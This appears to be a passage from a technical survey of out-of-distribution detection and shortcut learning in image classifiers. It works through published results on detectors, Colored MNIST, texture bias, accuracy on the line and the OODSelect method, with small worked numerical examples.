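Li and colleagues produced a similar failure by training a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', since nothing in training had required the network to tell the two apart. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled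 real trucks.

The opposite error occurs with ImageNet photographs that have several correct labels because they show several objects. Classifiers are unsure about these photographs even though they come from the training distribution. Logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from unknown classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

These cases show that the errors happen, but not how common they are. A network may learn a feature that training did not specifically reward. Separating ImageNet's 1,000 classes requires many more features than separating three, and some of those features will also distinguish new classes.

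### Splitting the error with an oracle

To measure this, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and gave each an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both known and unknown pictures. A real detector has no such examples of the unknowns. Let $A_O$ be the oracle's AUROC on held-out pictures and $A_M$ the AUROC of ordinary Mahalanobis distance. They also computed Mahalanobis distance after reducing the features to the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in which known and unknown pictures together varied most, and kept the best result, $A_P$. The shortfall of the ordinary detector then splits into three parts:

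$$1-A_M=\underbrace{(1-A_O)}_{\text{indistinguishable features}}+\underbrace{(A_P-A_M)}_{\text{irrelevant features}}+\underbrace{(A_O-A_P)}_{\text{other}}.$$

Even the oracle could not fully separate the harder unknowns. Irrelevant features were also a large problem. Selecting the best directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, and for the two transformers this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

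Irrelevant features can make new inputs harder to detect. Suppose a network has 512 independent features that follow bell curves, and horses differ from the known animals by three standard deviations in one of them. Using that feature alone, distance from the average detects horses with an AUROC of 97%. Using all 512, the squared distance averages 512 for known animals and 521 for horses, with a standard deviation of about 32 in both groups, and the AUROC falls to 58%. The useful feature is still included, but ordinary variation in the other 511 hides most of the difference.

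A developer can't discard those features in advance, because which features are useful depends on which unfamiliar inputs the classifier meets. In one transformer, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD significantly worsened detection of unfamiliar textures and plants.

Li and colleagues go too far in calling the oracle's error irreducible for any method that uses the same features, because their oracle is linear. If unknown pictures surround a cluster of known ones, a curved boundary can separate them but a flat one cannot. The finding about irrelevant features does not depend on that claim.

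Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in documents and text. When the unknown class was messages from a newsgroup about Mac hardware, every detector without access to unknowns scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while a linear classifier trained with labels for the unknowns scored 0.88. In one document test, however, a detector's AUROC was 0.326 because the supposedly unknown class had been in the training data. It rose to 0.911 after Balachandran removed that class and retrained the model.

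### Scale, ensembles and outliers

Larger models and broader training data help but have not solved the problem. On ImageNet-OOD, four logit-based scores from a small ResNet accepted 83% to 86% of unknowns at the threshold that accepts 95% of knowns (FPR95). With the largest model in the comparison, a version of DINOv2 trained on a large collection of web images, the same scores accepted 45% to 56%. Li and colleagues object that even with this model, the oracle's error was above 5% and the best detector did much worse than the oracle.

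Ensembles use a different signal. Several networks may fit the training data equally well and still give different predictions for a new input. This disagreement is a form of *epistemic uncertainty*, or uncertainty about which model is right. It is not the same as novelty, because with unlimited data from the known classes, all the plausible networks would converge and the disagreement would disappear, even for inputs from a new class such as horses. Li and colleagues also tested a classifier with uncertainty in its last layer, and its detection got worse as its training set grew.

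However, an argument about unlimited data has little bearing on networks with far more parameters than training examples. Their parameters can change in many ways without affecting any prediction on the training data. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, varies the parameters in exactly these ways and reports state-of-the-art OOD detection for large models. A test confined to the last layer leaves out most of these changes.

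Outlier exposure does supply outside information, but its results depend on the choice of outliers. When Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, it improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes in altered or differently sourced pictures. Adding an explicit "unknown" class also makes the results depend on the examples chosen. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknowns. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

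### How the argument fares against good benchmark scores

Some detection scores are surprisingly good if classifiers lack the information to detect new classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large classifier. The best detector's FPR95 was 1.2% on unfamiliar plants, 16.9% on the hand-checked NINCO set and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD.

These figures slightly overstate how well the detectors work, since each is the best result from 21 detectors on that test set. EVA02-L had also trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its unknown classes. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply in other models with this pretraining. Such successes are compatible with their argument, because the information came from the pretraining.

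Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a harder test from 655 pictures in ImageNet's own validation set. Annotators had given each picture one of the 1,000 standard labels, but closer inspection showed that none of the labels fit. One picture labelled "electric ray", for example, shows a Denison barb, another kind of fish. These pictures were collected in the same way as the known ones, so a detector can't tell them apart by photographic style. The lowest FPR95 among eight supervised classifiers was 64.4%.

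SigLIP 2, a model that matches pictures with text, had an FPR95 of 71.8% when it used only the names of the known classes. Adding names of similar classes that a language model had proposed lowered this to 51.3%, and adding the true names of the unknown classes lowered it to 6.0%. The model's features could distinguish almost all the unknowns once it had the right names to compare them with, which suggests that its main obstacle was not knowing which unknowns to expect.

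The test may unfairly penalise supervised classifiers, because ImageNet's training set probably contains similar labelling mistakes and a classifier may have learned to label some of these unknowns as the wrong known class. Even so, the contrast between 51.3% and 6.0% supports the fourth step of the argument better than the first. Broad training can produce features that separate new classes, but a detector still needs a way to find the relevant features.

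### Confidence far from the training data

ReLU networks become more confident, in the limit, as inputs move away from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that if almost any input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, the softmax probability of some class approaches 100%.

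The reason is the straight-line behaviour described earlier. Far enough along the ray, the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k^\top x)+a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ no longer change. The gap between two logits therefore grows at a constant rate, unless their slopes happen to be equal. With two classes and a gap of $0.5\alpha$, the confidence is 62% at $\alpha=1$ and 99.3% at $\alpha=10$. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only delays the rise.

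The theorem is about confidence, so it does not rule out every novelty score. Logits can grow apart without limit only if the features that feed them grow too, and Mahalanobis distance would then also grow and flag the input. The theorem is also compatible with the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues found, because it concerns inputs that move endlessly along a ray, which images can't do.

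Hein and colleagues prove that a classifier based on distances to stored training points avoids overconfidence on inputs far from all those points, giving nearly equal probabilities to every class. For ordinary networks, they propose a training method that penalises confidence on noise images and on the variations of them that make the network most confident. The method also reduced confidence on pictures from unrelated datasets and kept test error on the original task similar.

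### Why likelihood fails too

A *generative model* learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, so it seems better suited to detecting new ones. It assigns each picture a probability density, or likelihood, and one could reject pictures with a low likelihood.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, gives lower likelihoods to unfamiliar kinds of image. They trained it on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 pictures needed an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value and house numbers 2.39, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in each picture, that difference makes a typical house number about $10^{994}$ times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 picture. Two other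 types of generative model also gave house numbers the higher likelihood. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it gave CIFAR-10 pictures the lower likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the smaller variance of the new data. Suppose the known data have 100 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and the new data have the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.5. Known points lie about 10 from the centre and new points about 5. The density of the known distribution is highest at the centre, even though almost no known points lie that close to it. A typical new point therefore has a density $e^{37.5}$ times that of a typical known point.

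One could instead reject points at an atypical distance from the centre, but Li and colleagues point out that this choice is arbitrary. A point exactly at the centre has a very atypical distance, yet the average of its coordinates is perfectly typical. The quantity one actually wants is the probability that the input is new, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{new})}{p(x)}.$$

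A generative model of known data estimates only the denominator.

### When novelty is learnable

Li and colleagues give an example with a single variable, where known and new inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking them by value, with higher values treated as more likely to be new, gives 92.1%, although it corresponds to a very poor model of the known data. If the new inputs were centred on −2, the same ranking by value would give 7.9%.

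Zhen Fang and colleagues asked the general question in a 2022 paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* The one-variable example shows that the answer cannot be yes in every case. Suppose half of all inputs are new. If the new inputs are centred on 2, the best detector rejects everything above 1 and is wrong 15.9% of the time. If they are centred on −2, the best detector rejects everything below −1. The training data are identical in both cases, so the learner has to choose the same rule for both. The best compromise rejects everything beyond 1.34 on either side and is wrong 21.7% of the time. More data from the known classes will not reduce this error rate to 15.9%.

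One solution is to assume something about the unknowns, such as which side they will come from. Another is to assume that they barely overlap with the knowns. Whether they were centred on 10 or −10, rejecting everything beyond 5 in either direction would work almost perfectly. The learner then only has to find the edge of the known data. With many variables, it must also assume something about the shape of that edge, because countless boundaries fit any finite set of points.

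Zhang and colleagues appear to define OOD data as data whose distribution lies almost entirely where the training distribution has almost no probability. However, their definition covers inputs and labels together, so a photograph labelled "horse" can have zero probability in training even if it looks exactly like a photograph of a cow. A detector receives only the photograph, so it may be unable to tell that the data are new even when they meet this definition.

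### Shortcuts make rejection worse

A classifier that relies on a shortcut may accept an input that contains only the shortcut. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. They varied the share of birds on the matching background, then showed the classifier scenes with no birds. The table gives FPR95 for the energy score, averaged over four training runs.

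| Unknown pictures | 50% matching | 70% matching | 90% matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes without birds | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Mixed scenes (iSUN) | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| House numbers | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

The empty landscapes were the hardest to reject, and the classifier usually labelled them by their background. It classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

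When the shortcut was strengthened, the rise from 59.9% to 74.4% for these landscapes could be due to chance, because the standard deviation between runs was 12 to 13 points. The rise for mixed scenes is much larger relative to its spread. The classifier also accepted most of the empty landscapes even when background and label were unrelated, so a shared background can make detection harder without being a useful shortcut.

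Ming and colleagues found the same pattern in portraits. They trained a classifier to recognise grey hair using data in which most people with grey hair were men. The classifier then labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

Changing the score helped mainly with unrelated pictures. At 70% matching, replacing maximum softmax probability with Mahalanobis distance reduced FPR95 from 47.5% to 0.8% for unrelated pictures, but only from 74.7% to 69.4% for empty landscapes.

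Their theory explains why such inputs can receive any level of confidence. Let $s$ be the strength of the background cue, $\beta>0$ the classifier's reliance on it, and suppose the two classes are equally common. If the input contains nothing relevant to either class, the probability of the first class is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta s}}.$$

A cue with $2\beta s=2.94$ is enough for 95% confidence. If the classifier ignored the background, $\beta$ would be zero and the confidence would be 50%. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies this idea by fine-tuning classifiers to respond less to background regions of their training pictures.

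### Accepting the drawing and rejecting the horse

A detector that perfectly identified OOD inputs would reject the pencil drawing of a cow along with the horse. This conflict between the two tests affects how to interpret some of the failures above. Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that logit-based scores accepted about 95% of examples from a second dataset. They count this as a failure, but the second dataset, built from image captions, has the same task and the same three labels, so in an out-of-domain test the model is supposed to accept those examples.

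*Full-spectrum detection* scores a detector on both accepting known classes, in familiar and altered pictures, and rejecting new classes. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted pictures, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs to ImageNet's test pictures of known classes, and left the pictures of unknown classes unchanged. The table shows AUROC on near unknowns. GradNorm uses the gradients of the last layer, SHE compares features with a stored pattern for each class, and MOS trains the classifier with classes arranged in groups.

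| Method | Standard test | Full-spectrum test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 60.8% | 15.2 points |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 10.3 points |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 12.6 points |
| MOS | 72.9% | 66.2% | 6.7 points |

The combined AUROC understates how badly detectors handle the altered pictures, because it averages over about 50,000 of them and 45,000 original ones. For maximum softmax probability, the drop to 60.8% implies an AUROC of about 47% on the altered pictures alone. This means the detector tended to rate a known object in a new style as at least as novel as an unknown object in an ordinary photograph.

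Training with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each picture, raised SHE's full-spectrum AUROC to 69.7%, the best result on near unknowns. The classifier's accuracy on known classes rose only slightly, from 54.4% to 57.5%. By the same arithmetic, the classifier without AugMix labelled only about 35% of the altered pictures correctly. Rejecting many of these pictures would have prevented more wrong labels than right ones, yet full-spectrum AUROC counts every such rejection as a mistake.

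## Shortcuts, and benchmarks that do not expose them

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not wherever the task is posed. Whether a feature counts as one therefore depends on where people mean to use the classifier. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, make this exact. Let $\mathbb{D}$ be the set of domains that the classifier may face, and $L_D(h)$ the error rate of classifier $h$ in domain $D$. The target is the classifier with the smallest worst-case error,

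$$h^*=\arg\min_h\;\max_{D\in\mathbb{D}}L_D(h).$$

The features that $h^*$ uses are called invariant features, and the ones it ignores are called spurious features, or shortcuts. If $\mathbb{D}$ contains only cows in pasture and camels in desert, the colour of the ground is a good cue, but it becomes a shortcut if $\mathbb{D}$ also includes a domain of cows on beaches.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a small example in which several rules fit the same data. They trained a network to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so shape, location or a count of white pixels would each have separated the two, both in the training pictures and in held-out pictures of the same kind. The network learned location, and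 its accuracy fell to chance when Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken this shortcut, so the outcome depends on the architecture as well as the data.

Real shortcuts can be harder to guess. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token visible on the scan. It combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate and predicted reasonably well without learning much about pneumonia. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

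### Why ordinary training produces shortcuts

The simplest reason models learn shortcuts is that the shortcut carries information that the intended feature lacks. In the earlier cow and camel example, the colour rule classified 95% of the training photographs correctly and the shape rule 93%, so ERM selected the colour rule. Another reason is that networks trained by gradient descent, a step-by-step procedure, tend to learn simple features first, and a patch of green is simpler than the outline of a cow.

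Nagarajan and colleagues point out that networks use shortcuts even where neither explanation applies. They study tasks in which shape fully determines the label, a linear boundary on shape is enough to separate the classes, and the background matches the label only most of the time. In the simplest such task, one number represents shape and equals the label $y=\pm1$, while another represents background and equals $yB$ with probability $p$ and $-yB$ otherwise. A max-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points, ignores the background here, but ordinary training reaches that classifier only in the limit of infinitely long training.

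How long it relies on the background can be worked out by following gradient descent on the usual logistic loss. Let $w$ be the contribution of shape to the classifier's score and $u$ the contribution of background. Both start at zero, and at first they grow at rates of

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac12,\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=\frac{B^2(2p-1)}{2}.$$

With $p=0.95$ and $B=2$, the background's contribution at first grows 3.6 times as fast as that of shape. As long as $u$ exceeds $w$, the classifier labels every cow on sand a camel. Eventually $u$ settles at $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, about 1.5, while $w$ keeps growing, so shape comes to determine the label. But $w$ grows only with the logarithm of training time, and the classifier stays less confident on cows on sand than on cows on grass. Nagarajan and colleagues call this kind of cause a *statistical skew* because it comes from the imbalance between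 common and rare combinations of shape and background.

Their other cause, a *geometric skew*, affects even a classifier trained forever. Fitting thousands of varied animals by shape requires larger weights than fitting a handful. The solution with the smallest weights can therefore classify the many typical pictures by background and memorise the few exceptions by fine details of shape. Nagarajan and colleagues saw the effect with handwritten digits, using features that separated the two classes perfectly. They added a background value that correlated with the label in training but always indicated the wrong label in the test. The stronger they made the training correlation, the worse the max-margin classifier did.

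### Colored MNIST in numbers

Colored MNIST is the standard laboratory version of a shortcut. Its construction has three steps, which *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) follows in a variant that also rotates the digits:

1. Put the handwritten digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other.
2. Flip a share of the labels at random, 25% in the standard version.
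3. Colour each digit red or green so that the colour agrees with the label, flipped or not, at a chosen rate.

As before, colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training domains, and 10% of the time in the test domain. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses the same training rates. The training domains are equal in size, so colour is right for 85% of the pooled training data. Shape is right for 75% of the data in every domain, because of the flipped labels. The table shows what happens to 10,000 digits.

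| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both right | 6,375 | 750 |
| Only shape right | 1,125 | 6,750 |
| Only colour right | 2,125 | 250 |
| Both wrong | 375 | 2,250 |

Colour and shape indicate different labels for 3,250 training digits, and colour is right for 2,125 of those, or 65%. The most accurate rule in training therefore always follows colour. Shape affects only its confidence, which should be 94% when the cues agree and 65% when they don't. On the test digits, this rule gets 1,000 right, or 10%, while a rule based only on shape would get 7,500, or 75%. ERM's measured accuracy on this domain in DomainBed was 10.0%, almost exactly the accuracy predicted for the colour rule.

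ERM fails here even though the training algorithm works correctly. It finds the best rule for its training data, and the label noise guarantees that this rule uses colour. If step 2 flipped only 10% of the labels, shape would be right for 90% of the training digits and the best rule would follow shape. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports results on a version that must be less noisy, since a model trained on grey digits reaches 93% on it. With 500 training examples, ERM scored 69% out of distribution, 13 points below the grey-digit model. With 2,000 examples it scored 90%, 3 points below. More data helped there because shape was informative enough for the best rule to follow it. In the standard version, no amount of data from the same two domains would help.

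Adding training data from a different domain can make a model rely less on a shortcut. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to the usual three. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the added domain, accuracy on the reversed domain stayed far below accuracy on the others. When colour agreed only 20% of the time, the gap between domains shrank greatly. Averaging the training domains explains both results. With the 70% domain, colour is right for $(90+80+70)/3=80\%$ of the pooled data, more than the 75% for shape. With the 20% domain, colour is right for only $(90+80+20)/3=63\%$, so shape is the better cue.

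### Texture and shape

Unlike the shortcut in Colored MNIST, shortcuts in photographs are not assigned by hand, so researchers have to look for them. In the best-known attempt, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) used a style-transfer program to repaint pictures of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the shape 96% of the time. ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did so 22% of the time. The same architecture chose shape 81% of the time after training on a version of ImageNet with randomly repainted surfaces, where texture no longer predicts the label.

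An elephant-skinned cat has no natural label, so these percentages measure which cue dominates, not how often a network is wrong. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that texture is a real attribute of an object and often enough to classify it. Relying on texture reduces accuracy when the texture changes, as in a drawing.

ViT-22B, an image classifier with 22 billion parameters that Google researchers described in 2023, chose shape in 87% of such cases, much more often than ResNet-50. The preference for texture therefore depended on the network and its training data, and larger models have closed most of the gap with humans. But changing a model's preference between shape and texture would not remove other shortcuts, such as a hospital's metal token.

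### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), the largest early study of whether shortcuts are common in practice, compared more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. It plotted each model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. The points fell close to a straight line, and models that did better on the training distribution also tended to do better on the shifted one. If shortcuts were common, one would expect the opposite, because the models that exploit them best would do well on familiar data and badly elsewhere.

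The line appears most clearly on a *probit* scale, which replaces each accuracy by the matching point on a bell curve, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$. On this scale 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. A typical relation would be

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}})=\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})-0.5,$$

where ID stands for in-distribution. A model with 84.1% on familiar data would then score 69.1% on the new data, and one with 97.7% would score 93.3%. The table gives some of the fits, where an $R^2$ of 1 would mean that in-distribution accuracy predicts OOD accuracy perfectly.

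| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection of the same classes | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | new wildlife cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new wildlife cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

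Changing a model's size, hyperparameters, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. On these datasets, developers can apparently improve OOD accuracy just by improving ordinary accuracy.

Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. On Camelyon17, the tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, notably Gaussian noise, were also exceptions.

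Other researchers have concluded from the correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy that shortcuts seldom matter in practice, which is a stronger claim than Miller and colleagues made. They reason that a harmful shortcut would raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it elsewhere, and hardly any benchmark shows this pattern. But the pattern would also be absent if the shortcuts still worked in the benchmarks' new domains.

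### A two-feature example

A small model makes the objection precise. Suppose each picture has a shape feature and a background feature. Each follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on $+1$ for cows and $-1$ for camels, and the two are otherwise independent. In the new domain the shape feature behaves as before, but the centres of the background feature move to $+b'$ and $-b'$. A classifier adds the shape feature to $k$ times the background feature and answers "cow" if the total is positive. Its accuracies on the probit scale are

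$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})=\frac{1+k}{\sqrt{1+k^2}},\qquad \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}})=\frac{1+kb'}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}.$$

The table compares three classifiers in three possible new domains.

| Weight on background | Familiar domain | Slightly weaker shortcut ($b'=0.8$) | Much weaker shortcut ($b'=0.2$) | Reversed shortcut ($b'=-1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=0$ | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
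| $k=0.5$ | 91.0% | 89.5% | 83.7% | 67.3% |
| $k=1$ | 92.1% | 89.8% | 80.2% | 50.0% |

When $b'=0.8$, classifiers that are more accurate in the familiar domain are also more accurate in the new one, and the classifier that relies most on the background is the most accurate in both. An experimenter who saw only that column would conclude that relying on the background does no harm. The order reverses when $b'$ is 0.2 or $-1$. The most accurate classifier in the familiar domain, $k=1$, beats the pure shape classifier in the new domain only if $b'$ is above $\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41. A test exposes the shortcut only if the background's usefulness, $b'$, is below that value.

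In a 2025 paper on whether benchmarks with accuracy on the line are misspecified, Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions of this kind for a shift to reveal reliance on shortcuts. The earlier condition, that the test must reverse or sufficiently weaken the shortcut, comes from a workshop version, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. Both papers conclude that accuracy on the line disappears where the condition holds.

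That last step depends on which models the experimenter compares. Suppose every model has $k=1$, and the models differ only in that some had less training, which adds noise to both features. The extra noise multiplies both probit values by the same factor. With $b'=0.2$, the OOD value is then always 0.6 times the familiar one, so the models lie exactly on an upward-sloping line. A half-trained model might score 76.0% in the familiar domain and 66.4% in the new one, and a fully trained model 92.1% and 80.2%. All of them score lower in the new domain than a pure shape classifier, which would reach 84.1% but was not among the models trained. A line can therefore mean either that the test leaves the shortcut intact or that all the models rely on it to the same degree.

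A negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is a reason to look for a shortcut, but it does not establish that there is one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data, combined with many irrelevant "nuisance" features, can be enough to make the correlation negative.

### The audit of popular datasets

Salaudeen and colleagues examined the leading OOD datasets and found that most showed accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI, the datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, and a benchmark is *misspecified* if a model that uses every correlation in its training data still does well on the test. Such misspecification would help to explain why well-tuned ERM matched the specialised methods in DomainBed, since a method designed to ignore shortcuts can do no better than ERM if ignoring them brings no advantage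 on the test.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* suggests a competing explanation. It contrasts Colored MNIST, where the shortcut is a single strong signal that shifts a great deal, with DomainBed's photographs and drawings, where shifts are subtle and involve many features at once. On this view, shortcuts may well hurt performance on DomainBed, but the specialised methods cannot isolate them. A model that ignored the shortcuts would then score higher on these benchmarks, whereas it would gain nothing if the benchmarks were misspecified.

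Few datasets pass the audit. Colored MNIST satisfies the condition by construction. For real-world data, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. A pandemic changes who gets a chest X-ray and why, but not what a collapsed lung looks like, so old associations between the patient's circumstances and the diagnosis may no longer hold. Salaudeen and colleagues also advise against averaging results over datasets, because the average will hide one dataset that exposes shortcuts among several that do not.

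A benchmark that is "misspecified" for one purpose may still suit another. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates *correlation shift*, in which the link between a feature and the label changes, from *diversity shift*, in which the new domain contains features that the old ones lacked, such as pencil strokes. It describes diversity shift as the dominant kind in most earlier datasets. A benchmark of drawings can reasonably test whether a model copes with an unfamiliar appearance, even if it contains no reversed shortcut. If a hospital expects its future patients to resemble the benchmark's new domain, the model with the best benchmark score is still the right choice, but that score is not evidence that the model ignores shortcuts.

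The methods that Yu and colleagues tested for predicting accuracy on unlabelled data fail when the data consist of subgroups defined by a strong shortcut. When the subgroups were the seven classes of PACS, five of these methods still ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. An operator who used these methods to monitor a model would therefore get the least warning of failures caused by strong shortcuts.

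### OODSelect

Even a benchmark with a clear upward line may contain pictures on which the trend runs the other way. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, present a method for finding them, called OODSelect:

1. Train between 710 and 4,200 varied models on the familiar domains of a dataset. Record each model's in-distribution accuracy and which examples from the unseen domain it classifies correctly.
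2. Choose a subset size $S$ and give every unseen example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\,\mathrm{acc}^{\,s}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

where the first term is the correlation, across models, between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples. The second keeps the subset at the intended size.

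The researchers count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table lists the largest subset that reached this level on each dataset. The rank correlation in the last column uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Dataset | Correlation, full test set | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
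| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS sketches | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The claim that such subsets sometimes make up more than half of the test set holds for the chest X-rays. It may also hold for CivilComments, where the experiment tested no subset sizes between 47% and 95%. For PACS and hospital 5 of Camelyon17, the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models probably cause the reversal there.

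A reversed subset can also be much larger than the set of pictures on which the better model does worse. Suppose that, out of 100 pictures, the better model gets 20 right that the weaker one got wrong, gets 10 wrong that the weaker one got right, and does equally well on the other 70. Its accuracy is 10 points higher. But on a subset made up of the 10 lost pictures, the 70 unchanged ones and 9 of the 20 gained ones, it gets one fewer right than the weaker model. This reversed subset contains 89% of the test set, although the better model does worse on only 10% of the test set. The 77% for chest X-rays therefore does not mean that better models did worse on 77% of the X-rays.

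### Could selection create the pattern?

Choosing examples because they show a negative correlation will produce one by chance in any large collection. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues select the examples using 60% of the models, tune the procedure on another 20%, and compute the final correlations on the remaining 20%. A chance pattern in the first group would not reappear in the last. Related architectures might make the same mistakes, so a further experiment split the models by architecture, with, for example, ResNets in one group and transformers in the other. The strength of the correlations changed, but the conclusion did not. Random subsets of the same size as the selected ones kept the positive correlation of the full test set, as expected if the selection mattered.

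These controls show that the reversal comes from the chosen examples and not from the choice of models. The examples have no similar control, because the final correlations were computed on the same examples that the procedure selected. It is still unknown whether anyone could predict which new X-rays would produce the same reversal.

The controls also do not show that shortcuts are the cause. Wrong labels could have the same effect. In a two-class task, a model that classifies a mislabelled picture correctly is marked wrong, so better models score lower on such examples. Hospitals that apply different standards to borderline X-rays would cause a similar reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues try to rule out general difficulty, including label noise, by selecting the examples that models most often misclassify, and they find correlations near zero. But the correlation for the 1,000 hardest X-rays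 is 0.00 probably because hardly any model gets any of them right, so their scores barely vary. For the 7,500 hardest it is −0.44. On slides from hospital 5, the rank correlation for the 2,500 hardest is −0.74, about the same as the lowest value that OODSelect reached there, −0.71.

Other evidence from Salaudeen and colleagues suggests that wrong labels are not the explanation. They tested vision-language models without training them on the tasks, and the correlations on the selected examples were all positive, including 0.84 for Terra Incognita and 0.62 for VLCS. If most of the selected pictures had wrong labels, the better vision-language models should have done worse on them too. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating the positive correlations as evidence of robustness, because neither set of pictures was reliably inside or outside those models' training data.

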